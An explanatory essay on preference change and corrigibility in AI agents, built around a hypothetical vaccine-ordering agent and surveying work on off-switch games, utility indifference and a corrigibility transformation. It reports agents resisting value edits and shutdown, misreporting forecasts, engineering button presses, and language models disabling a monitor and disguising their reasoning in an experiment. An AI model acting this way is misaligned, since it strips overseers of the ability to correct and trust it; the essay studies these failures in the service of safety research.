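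Nobody would normally attribute such a belief to a traveller. One reader asked how the traveller's choice could be correlated with a hidden fact about the world. Demski agreed that the correlation is strange but said it follows from the theory. Other systems of axioms rule it out, which he considers cheating.

He concludes that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation, and that a probability may be better understood as how much an agent cares about what happens in a possible world. If so, there may be no fact about whether the vaccine agent's beliefs or its values changed. But the mathematics alone doesn't establish this because, as another reader pointed out, it doesn't require us to call the width of an arrow a probability. We ordinarily expect someone's credences to guide their predictions as well as their choices, and the traveller may be able to say, before he reaches the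 fork, what he expects to find.

The rotation is impossible if some claims are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, because any rotation would take some arrow past the vertical, so the probabilities are unique in that case. That doesn't help with the vaccine agent, because it counts lives and the number of people it can save is limited.

### Agents that make mistakes

Both arguments so far assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They imagine an observer who already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to know what she is trying to achieve. They describe her by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases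 and errors. The observer has to find a pair such that:

p(R) = the person's behaviour

Far too many pairs of reward function and planner fit the observed behaviour, because for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour. The vaccine agent might want nothing, and have a planner that produces the same orders whatever it wants. It might want only to place the exact orders it places. Or it might want to avoid placing them, and have a planner that always picks the action it wants least.

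Scientists often prefer the simplest of the theories that fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The three strange pairs are about as simple as any pair can be, because each adds very little to a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible pair also has to specify which behaviour is mistaken, and by how much. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how far this distorted each person's decisions, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

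Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this part of their argument is mostly qualitative. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might use something like a person's real goals and reasoning. In that case, the sensible pair might be as simple as the strange ones.

But they also have a result that doesn't depend on this. If a reward function and a planner together fit someone's behaviour, they still fit it when both are reversed. An agent that wants to save lives and plans well will act exactly like one that wants people to die and always chooses what it thinks will work worst. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so a preference for simplicity hardly favours either pair.

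An observer who gets the reward function wrong can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, under which any policy someone follows without knowing the true reward function could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

The switch to vaccine B may also have happened because the agent has become worse at planning since last month, while its beliefs and values have stayed the same. To rule this out, the engineer has to assume something about how well it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative". They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, and observation alone can't explain that agreement.

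### Explaining every change by fixed tastes

Some economists have chosen one description and used it for everyone. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They argue that when behaviour changes, an economist should look for changes in prices and incomes, defined broadly to include the value of a person's time and skills.

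Their method is to distinguish what people buy from what they ultimately want. A household uses goods, time and knowledge to produce what it wants, such as enjoyment of music. Someone who listens to a lot of good music gets better at appreciating it, so an hour of listening produces more enjoyment than it used to. She may therefore listen more, even though her taste for that enjoyment is the same.

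Heroin works the other way round, because each use makes it less effective at producing the euphoria the addict wants. He then needs more heroin to get the same euphoria. If this doesn't reduce his demand for euphoria much, he will use more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria. On this account, his tastes are the same as they were before his first dose.

Fashion seems harder to explain, and Stigler and Becker say it appears to contradict their thesis in an especially striking way. People once bought bustles, and now hardly anybody does. But they treat fashionable clothing as one of many ways to gain social prestige, along with large cars and elaborate parties. If bustles no longer impress anyone, people may stop wearing them without caring any less about prestige.

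They explain the effect of advertising as a change in what people believe. An advertisement convinces consumers, rightly or wrongly, that a product will give them more of what they already want. Someone who buys an expensive watch after seeing an advertisement may have always wanted prestige and only now believe that the watch would provide it.

Stigler and Becker assume that tastes are fixed because the assumption is useful, and they don't claim to have proved it. They argue that an economist who blames a change of taste tends to stop looking for other causes. Their account also predicts that a tax on cigarettes should reduce addicts' smoking less than a similar increase in the cost of music would reduce listening. But someone who thinks that heroin changes people's tastes could accept the same predictions. If the predictions are correct, they support Stigler and Becker's model of demand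 but don't show that tastes never change.

Bradley replies by asking how much each kind of model can explain. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* interprets the thesis as the claim that fixed, universal tastes provide a general framework for explaining behaviour. Of the three models it compares, only generalised conditioning can describe the addict as wanting something new, and it also allows for what he has learned about the drug.

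Dietrich and List complain that treating fundamental preferences as fixed makes them an inexplicable part of who a person is. Their reason-based model explains some preference changes by changes in what is salient to the person. For example, a man who has suffered from gallstones may start choosing food because it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

But Stigler and Becker could explain the gallstones case too. The man has always wanted both pleasure and freedom from pain, and rich food has become a riskier way to get pleasure because it might bring the pain back. The two explanations would predict different behaviour if he were completely cured and knew it. He should go back to butter and cream if only the risk had put him off, but he may not if he no longer cares about rich food. A defender of fixed tastes could still answer that the man has lost the skill of enjoying it,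 and this is hard to refute because anyone can invent such a skill after the fact.

### How a change of values could pass as learning

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 that strain X is spreading and 0.4 that strain Y is, and counts every life equally. Someone then edits its utility function so that a life counts half as much if strain X is spreading and 1.75 times as much if strain Y is. Vaccine A is then worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 35 = 44, and vaccine B is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 157.5 = 75.

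These are the same values the agent would have assigned after the unreliable laboratory test pointed to Y. An observer who saw only the agent's orders couldn't tell whether it had read a report or someone had edited its values. Judged by the agent's original goals, switching to B gains 31 expected lives if the report was genuine but loses 8 if someone edited the agent's values.

If an agent accepts new beliefs but refuses new values, anyone who wants to change its values therefore has a reason to describe the change as a correction to its beliefs. The side-effects edit could be presented this way. Using Stigler and Becker's method, someone could say that the agent wanted healthy people all along and has only now learned that side effects make them less healthy. That would be true of an agent whose original goal was health, but not of the vaccine agent, whose goal was to save lives. The vaccine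 agent's past orders might not show which of these goals it had.

Mistakes can also happen without deception. If developers retrain the agent on data mostly from places where strain Y was common, it may order more of vaccine B, as they expected, but because the training taught it to care more about people in those places.

### Testing beliefs against the world

Beliefs should match the facts in a way that values need not, so the engineer can test an agent's beliefs against what happened. Suppose she has records of 1,000 outbreaks in which the evidence was much like last month's, and strain X spread in 600 of them. An agent that assigns strain X a probability of 0.6 in such cases is well calibrated, meaning that things happen about as often as it expects, while an agent that assigns 0.3 is poorly calibrated.

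So she should ask the agent for forecasts as well as orders. If it gives strain X a probability of 0.6 but orders B, its beliefs look sound and she should suspect its values or its planning. If it gives 0.3, she can ask what evidence changed its forecast and whether that evidence justifies such a large change.

A real change of belief should also affect other forecasts. If the agent's credence in strain X had fallen to 0.3, its credence that schools would close should have risen from 0.26 to 0.38. An agent whose values had changed instead would have no reason to revise that forecast. It could fake the revision, but it would have to do the same for everything else that depended on the strain, and any forecast that turned out wrong would count against it.

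The engineer could also test the agent in simulated outbreaks where a fair coin decides the strain, and let it verify that the coin is fair. An agent that counts lives equally will order B, by 65 to 60. One that counts a life as two under strain X and as four-sevenths under strain Y will order A. To interpret the result, she has to assume that the agent accepts the odds and plans competently, but she can check the first assumption by asking it to predict the coin.

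All these tests assume the agent reports its forecasts honestly. An agent that wanted to order vaccine B might report a low probability for strain X to get the order approved. Repeated checks would expose this if it happened often, but they would do little about an agent that was honest for 1,000 ordinary outbreaks and misreported its beliefs in the one that mattered most. Calibration is also hard to measure for events that have never happened before.

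An agent that only wants to protect its present goals may not need to identify the source of a preference change, since it has the same reason to refuse an arbitrary change to its credences as a change to its values. It can refuse the change unless evidence justifies the successor's choices by the agent's present goals. This avoids much of the difficulty, but the agent must know its present goals and judge the evidence well.

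The designers have a harder task because they must distinguish corrections to the agent's values from false beliefs. They may want the agent to accept some of the corrections but reject every false belief.

### Looking inside

Two agents that behave alike may work differently inside. If the vaccine agent keeps its credences in one file and its utilities in another, the engineer can open both. The two descriptions of its choices imply different contents for those files, so she can see which description is right.

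Most systems don't come with labels. Armstrong takes up this problem in *Learning human preferences* and distinguishes three levels of knowledge about a system. With black-box knowledge, an observer knows only how the system responds to every input. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the responses. Structured white-box knowledge also adds what the parts of the algorithm mean, such as which part holds beliefs and which holds preferences.

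He argues that the second level doesn't automatically lead to the third. A diagram might show observations feeding into two modules, one for beliefs and one for preferences, which both feed into a third that selects actions. Swapping the labels on the first two would leave the diagram's structure unchanged. Choosing the simplest labelling doesn't help either, because it may reduce "beliefs" and "preferences" to wires and call nearly everything else the action selector.

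Further assumptions about beliefs and preferences can make them easier to tell apart. Armstrong suggests that observations should affect preferences much less than beliefs, or at least much more slowly. If an agent's values are stable, this assumption would help label its parts as beliefs or preferences. But the assumption is risky when looking for a change of values, because if an edit or a training run suddenly altered the agent's values, the rule might label the part that changed as a belief.

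A reader of the post raised a different worry, that a system may have no part corresponding to its preferences. The preferences might instead depend on many parts at once, so that an observer could calculate them even though the system itself never does. Another reader thought the division would often be useful anyway. For example, when hockey teams change ends, it is much easier to explain what happens by saying that each team now wants to score in the other goal than by describing every player's movements again. Armstrong replied that researchers would have to find out by experiment how easy the division is to discover.

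An engineer with access to the vaccine agent could run such an experiment. Suppose she finds a quantity inside the agent that falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when the agent reads the laboratory report. She could change that quantity by hand and see what else changes. If the agent's forecast about schools changes along with its order, the quantity probably functions as a credence. If changing another quantity affects the order but none of the forecasts, that quantity is more likely to belong to the agent's values or its planning. To tell which, she could check whether changing it affects the agent's choice when the agent already knows which strain is spreading and only has to compare 100 lives with 40.

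## Building agents that accept correction

The vaccine agent's developers want to retrain it to weigh side effects. Under the agent's current utility function, the change would lose 8 lives, so the agent has a reason to stop them. They could add a penalty for resistance to the utility function. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that this is a bad design, because the agent would still gain by keeping its goal and would look for kinds of resistance that the penalty didn't cover. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

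"Corrigibility" favours removing an agent's reason to resist correction. The paper also requires a corrigible agent to do more than tolerate correction. The agent must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, it should repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, and it must stay correctable when it rewrites its code or builds other systems. Researchers have tried to produce this behaviour by making the agent unsure of its goal, compensating it for changes to the goal, and rewarding it as if it had refused the changes.

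### A fixed goal the agent is unsure about

Suppose the developers had instead given the vaccine agent, from the start, the goal of doing what the health ministry wants. The agent knows that the ministry wants to save lives. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the ministry also considers vaccine A's side effects as bad as losing 20 lives, and a 50% chance that the ministry doesn't count them at all.

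| | Side effects count (0.5) | Side effects don't count (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 48 | 68 | 58 |
| Vaccine B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Better vaccine for each answer | 60 | 68 | 64 |

If the agent has to decide now, it orders B. If it asks the ministry first, it can order B when side effects count and A when they don't, which raises the expected score from 60 to 64. So the agent prefers to ask, even though the answer has a 50% chance of reversing its choice. Good's theorem therefore also applies to information about what the ministry values, not just to information about strains.

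This vaccine agent only has to learn something about a goal it had all along to start weighing side effects, whereas the original agent would have needed new values. The change is therefore belief-driven.

Researchers call this approach value learning. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes two ways to model it. In the first, an agent has a probability distribution over possible values and updates it as information comes in. In the second, each agent in a series uses new information to choose the values of the next. The second model makes it easier to see the danger that each agent may have its own reasons for preferring one successor to another.

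Suppose the programmers made the ministry's answer define the agent's goal. The agent would score 68 if the ministry said that side effects don't count and 60 if it said that they do, so the agent would try to persuade the officials to say that they don't. An agent that treats the answer as evidence of what the ministry already wants has no such motive. If it dictated the answer, it would learn nothing from it, and its expected score would stay at 60 instead of rising to 64.

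Even this second agent would refuse an edit to its code that made it serve the maker of vaccine A instead of the ministry, for the same reason that the original agent refused the side-effects edit.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to an agent that people may want to switch off. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

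A rational human will stop the robot exactly when U is negative. The two quantities to compare are therefore:

Value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

Value of the better alternative = max(E[U], 0)

The first can't be lower than the second, and it is higher if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the vaccine agent plans to close schools. It thinks there is an 80% chance that this would be worth 50 to the ministry and a 20% chance that it would be harmful, with a value of −100. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 50 = 40, because the officials would stop the plan if it was harmful. Disabling its off switch would therefore lower the agent's expected value by 20.

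The human's decision has to depend on whether the action is good. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching the agent off regardless of how good its plan was, waiting would be worth only 10, and the agent would do better to act at once.

Officials also make mistakes. If they decide wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 40 − 60e, so the agent should still wait unless they are wrong more than a third of the time. But if the agent is 98% sure that its plan is good, acting at once is worth 47, and waiting is better only if the officials are wrong less than about 4% of the time. If the agent were certain, it would bypass officials who had any chance of stopping it by mistake.

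Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a human who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. They assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and derive:

Advantage of waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

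An agent that follows the formula may ignore people, and sometimes it is right to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer her an off switch.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates a human's utilities from the preferences she communicates. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If she isn't, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities, and even then it might not.

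Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. A more uncertain robot was more likely to wait but produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the agent thinks it knows enough

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information about U might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act.

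The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, turned this into a general objection to the approach favoured by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the vaccine agent reads the minutes of every ministry meeting and concludes that side effects count for exactly 20. It has no more questions, so it behaves like an agent with a fixed utility function. If the officials tell it to order a third vaccine that it scores at 45, it will conclude that they are making a mistake, because vaccine B scores 60. An agent that expects to reach this point may also resist a shutdown today, so that it can finish reading and act on what it has learned.

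The agent defers to people only because it thinks their decisions reveal what they want. Making it believe that it can't learn what they want by watching them might keep it uncertain, but it would then have no reason to let them switch it off.

Defenders of value learning reply that an agent may do nothing wrong if it stops deferring once it knows better. If its original list of possible goals included the right one, and it has weighed the evidence properly, then by the officials' own values it is right to order B. On this view, an agent that always let people overrule it, even when it had good evidence that they were confused, would not be reasoning well.

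The reply depends on which possibilities the programmers listed. If the ministry also cares about sharing doses fairly between regions and the programmers left this out, the agent becomes confident of a wrong answer, and no amount of reading will correct it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because it is unsure only about the colour, it has reason to listen to people about that but not about whether to make paperclips.

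Soares and colleagues had made a similar point about an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would be eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

Some researchers who accept this still think uncertainty could help for a long time, because the agent may take years to learn everything it can, and people may meanwhile get better at describing what they want. This hope is reasonable if the agent's list of possible goals includes the right one. But it offers little protection against a bad list, which is what many researchers wanted corrigibility to provide. The list is harder to write because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, learning what people want from what they do requires assumptions about their mistakes.

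### Compensating the agent for a change

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with an AI whose motives nobody is sure of. Someone keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But it would have no reason to do so if it didn't care whether the explosives went off.

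Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a switch that changes an AI from one utility function to another. The AI should want to keep the switch working even if it can modify itself, but it should not want to get the switch pressed or to prevent anyone from pressing it.

Soares and colleagues work this out for a shutdown button. The agent first takes an action a₁, then sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. It has a normal utility function U_N and a second function, U_S, that rewards shutting down. If shutting down is worth too little, the agent will try to protect the button from being pressed. If it is worth too much, the agent will try to get someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The solution is a correction f:

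U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁), if somebody presses it

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts the utility it expects from U_S.

The same method applies to the side-effects edit. Without the edit, the original vaccine agent orders A and expects 68. With it, the agent orders B, which scores 60 under the new function. The correction is 68 − 60 = 8, so the agent expects 68 with or without the edit. It still orders B after the edit, because the 8 points are added whichever vaccine it chooses. Nobody has to supply anything worth 8 lives, since the points are only a number added in the agent's calculation.

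The correction has to change as circumstances change. If a larger shipment raised A's score to 78, the edited agent would still order B, by 60 to 58, but the correction would have to rise to 18. If it stayed at 8, the agent would again have a reason to resist.

Soares and colleagues prove that their agent shuts down when it sees that someone has pressed the button, and that it won't accept even a tiny loss merely to change the chance of a press. They also find two serious problems.

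An indifferent agent doesn't bother to keep itself correctable. Suppose the vaccine agent is writing a program to place its orders. A version that the developers can update takes an hour longer to write, and the delay loses 0.1 lives. A version they can't update will keep ordering A whatever happens.

| Ordering program | Score without the edit | Score after the edit | Correction | Total after the edit |
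|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts updates | 67.9 | 59.9 | 8 | 67.9 |
| Ignores updates | 68 | 48 | 20 | 68 |

The agent writes the program that ignores updates. This program scores much lower under the new function, 48 against 59.9, but the correction makes up the whole difference. The agent won't accept even the slightest inconvenience now to avoid bad consequences after an update, however severe they would be. This matters for shutdown because if an agent has set other agents to work, shutting down the first may not stop the rest (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review*).

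The other problem is that the agent may try to "manage the news". Suppose it will get 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected score, given that the button isn't pressed, would be 10. The correction would give it the same 10 points when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

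The vaccine agent could do something similar by making sure its developers edit it whenever strain Y is spreading. It would then go unedited only when strain X is spreading, in which case vaccine A saves 100 people, so the agent would value this arrangement at 100. If it couldn't press the button itself, it might commit to doing something destructive whenever strain Y appeared, so that the developers would step in.

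Soares and colleagues think this second problem may be fixable. The agent could evaluate what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of looking only at the cases in which nobody does. They are less hopeful about the first problem, because an agent that behaves exactly as it would without a button has no reason to use resources on the button, and keeping itself correctable will sometimes require them. They mention that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

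### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026; first released in 2025) proposes a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts updates. Counterintuitively, the method begins by letting the agent refuse them.

Suppose the developers will send the side-effects edit tomorrow, and the vaccine agent can spend today disabling the line they will use, which would mean saving 3 fewer lives. If it has no way to refuse the edit, it will disable the line, because it would then save 65 lives instead of 60. If it can simply refuse, it has no reason to waste a day on the line. Letting the agent refuse freely therefore removes its reason to prevent an update in any way that sacrifices lives, including ways the developers haven't thought of. The developers still have to stop the agent from refusing.

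Hudson does this by changing what the agent is rewarded for. The agent predicts how well each action would serve its original goal in the long run if it refused any update. It then gets that amount as its reward whether it refuses or not, plus a small bonus if it accepts:

R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ × [i = 1]

Here s is the situation, a₀ is an action combined with refusing updates, and a₁ is the same action combined with accepting them. Q is the long-run value by the original goal. The bonus δ is added only if i is 1. With a bonus of 1, the vaccine agent's options look like this:

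| Action | Value by the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally and refuse the edit | 68 | 68 |
| Work normally and accept the edit | 60 | 69 |
| Disable the line and refuse | 65 | 65 |
| Disable the line and accept | 65 | 66 |

The agent works normally and accepts the edit because Hudson also makes it myopic, meaning that it pursues only the reward for its current action. It takes the future into account only through the prediction Q. Since it isn't trying to collect future rewards, it has no reason to resist a change in its future preferences.

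Hudson uses "corrigible" in a stricter sense than usual. A goal is corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive every update sent through the designated channels would not change the agent's best actions. The original vaccine agent fails this test when it can't refuse the edit, because it disables the line only to stop the edit from changing its goal. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives the agent a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

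Goal tampering is the opposite fault, in which an agent changes its goal because the new goal is easier to satisfy. To test for it, Hudson takes each outcome in which the goal has changed and caps its value at what it would have been worth if the goal had been preserved. If the cap alters the agent's best actions, the goal encourages tampering. For example, the edit that scores every outcome 100 would attract a hedonistic agent without the cap but not with it. Hudson's agents get their reward after they choose an action and before they carry it out, so any change the action makes to the goal comes too late to raise the reward.

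Under the main theorem, the transformed goal is corrigible, and until someone requests an update, the agent does as well by its original goal as it would have without the transformation. The theorem holds only if, under the original goal, it doesn't matter in itself which goal the agent has. The performance result also requires that the same action have the same results whatever the agent's goal is. This rules out the case of the supplier who reads the vaccine agent's code, which the theorem of Everitt and colleagues also excludes. Hudson expects the transformed agent to do better in many such cases, because people will be more willing to cooperate with a corrigible agent.

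The design has a drawback that is not reflected in the theorem. The agent plans as though no update will take effect, so it doesn't prepare for one. For example, the vaccine agent might sign a five-year contract for vaccine A the day before its developers teach it to prefer vaccine B.

To make the goal recursively corrigible, Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that aren't corrigible, large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by creating them. The penalty would stop the vaccine agent from writing the ordering program that ignores updates. But it requires a list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson leaves a complete definition of those actions to later work. Free refusal made this kind of list unnecessary for the agent's own updates.

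Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks that move around a grid. In one test, the agent had to cross two tiles that usually triggered a shutdown. It was supposed to obey only one of them, the designated channel. Buttons could disable either tile. Across 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs when both tiles were active and 92% when only the designated one was. These rates are near the maximum, since the tile worked only 90% of the time. Agents with ordinary training, or with an extra reward for shutting down, accepted in fewer than 10% of runs. When only the designated tile was active, agents that couldn't refuse a shutdown learned to press its button instead in about 80% of runs.

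In a second test, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruits could trigger an update that would make them avoid unripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted an update in 95% to 98% of the test environments, while ordinary agents did so in about 5%. Agents that couldn't refuse updates mostly avoided the fruits that could trigger them. A large reward for accepting worked nearly as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but when fruit was scarce, agents accepted an update in 74% of environments.

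The third test gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them to cheat, warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them, and gave them a command that disabled the monitor. When the prompt gave them the goal of passing without being caught, they disabled the monitor in 73% of cases. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost none.

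This last result is much weaker evidence than the grid tests. The prompt for the transformed goal told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so a model that simply followed instructions would have produced the same figures. Hudson didn't train any language model on the transformed reward, but suggests doing so as a next step.

Even a perfectly corrigible agent can do harm before anyone corrects it, and it will accept a bad correction as readily as a good one. Hudson warns that an update could replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves a few people, so it matters who controls the designated channels.

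### When the agent can change what people want

An agent that defers to the ministry may find it easier to change the ministry's mind than to satisfy it. The value learner gains nothing by dictating the officials' answer, because that wouldn't change what they want. But if it could persuade them to stop caring about side effects, vaccine A would really be worth 68 to them. The agent therefore has to know whether its goal refers to what they wanted before or after the persuasion.

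*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of sequential decisions so that a person's reward function, which scores what the AI does, depends on her state of mind. The AI's actions can change that state. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by all the reward functions she could come to have.

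In their example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. An AI that adds up his scores as they come in will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The original Bob wants the AI never to do this, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which of a person's evaluations should count.

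| Rule | Evaluations that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Can lock in her early views |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | May leave the AI little to do |
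| Myopic reward | Hers of the next step only | Makes the AI less capable and can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All she could come to have | May permit only inaction |

The last rule allows the AI to influence a person only if the result is at least as good as leaving them alone according to every one of their possible reward functions. In Bob's case, this means the AI does nothing.

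An AI that uses a person's initial evaluations gains nothing by making her easier to please, but it can still change her preferences as a side effect of satisfying them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI that serves this initial wish will encourage him to become one. He will then hate being a poet, but the AI will keep encouraging him.

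They argue that existing systems already use some of these rules without anyone having chosen them. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks resemble the first rule. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles the second, which may help explain why such models flatter the people who rate them.

Ammann's criteria for legitimate change are one way to decide which influence to allow, and Carroll and colleagues cite her work on how hard this is to specify. Hudson cites their paper but asks whether an agent allows updates at all, not which moment's preferences it should serve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) addresses the same problem as Carroll and colleagues. In its proposal, the AI improves a person's estimated well-being within limits set by her meta-preferences, which here restrict how the AI may change her over time. With such a limit, the officials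 could let the vaccine agent show them new data on side effects but forbid it to wear them down with repeated appeals.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers of language models publish documents that describe how the models should behave, and try to train the models to match. They can't add a correction term to a utility function, because the models have no written one.

Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that asks its Claude models not to undermine the ability of those legitimately responsible for them to correct, retrain or shut them down. A model may disagree openly, propose alternatives or decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work or resist retraining to get its way. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec bar models from adopting goals of their own, such as preserving themselves or evading shutdown.

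In its constitution, Anthropic also asks that this commitment not depend on the model's doubts about its own judgement. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the agent has no reason to defer to fallible people once it is certain. If the vaccine agent followed the constitution and were sure that side effects shouldn't count, it would tell its developers so and then let them retrain it.

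## What happens when AI systems revise themselves

An agent that accepts correction may still change itself in ways nobody asked for. The reassuring theorem of Everitt and colleagues covers only agents that always find the best option. No real system does, so we also need to know what happens to an agent whose choices are only close to the best.

### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model but make the agent imperfect. The agent either chooses actions slightly worse than the best available, or chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too steep a discount rate. Only choosing worse actions can make the agent keep getting worse as it modifies itself.

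The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step and multiplies a utility that is k steps away by γᵏ. The most it can expect in total is therefore 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. Suppose that at the start, the agent's choice is worth at most ε less than the best one. At step t, the policy it is then running may be worse than its initial policy, but on average the loss is at most:

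Loss at step t = min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ) )

The proof relies on the agent discounting the future. If the policy running at step t will lose δ from then on, the agent at step 1 counts this as a loss of γᵗ⁻¹ × δ. Its whole error at step 1 is at most ε, so δ can't be more than ε / γᵗ⁻¹. The other limit, 1 / (1 − γ), is the most the agent can lose.

Suppose the vaccine agent places one order a month, a perfect order scores 1, and γ is 0.9. The maximum discounted total is then 10, and the agent accepts any plan within 0.1 of the best one, a margin equal to 1% of that maximum.

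| Month | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. A vaccine agent of this kind would order perfectly for 44 months, installing a successor each month, but the successor that took over in month 45 would never order anything. Seen from month 1, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁴⁴ = 0.097, so the plan is good enough, even though the agent loses everything from month 45 on.

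An agent that couldn't modify itself and chose within 0.1 of the best option in every situation would still be ordering vaccines in month 45, because stopping then would be 10 worse than continuing. The self-modifying agent only has to meet that standard in month 1. It tolerates a disaster that is far enough away, but its preferences don't reverse over time as they would with hyperbolic discounting. With a γ of 0.99 and the same 1% tolerance, the limit takes about 460 months to reach the maximum.

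Someone who cared as little about month 45 as the agent does in month 1 would have no reason to complain. But Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Such designers would still want people to get vaccines in month 45.

An agent that chooses perfectly but has imperfect knowledge doesn't decay like this, because it refuses any modification that looks worse to it. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ). With an error of 0.01, the vaccine agent would lose at most 0.2 out of 10, whether in month 1 or month 45. Wrong beliefs can cause larger losses. If the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by at most 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. In both cases, the limit is the same for an agent that can't modify itself.

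This stability has a drawback, because a perfect optimiser will go on ignoring side effects if its programmers forgot about them. The model includes no way for people to correct the agent, and Tětek and colleagues see their result as an argument for more research on corrigibility.

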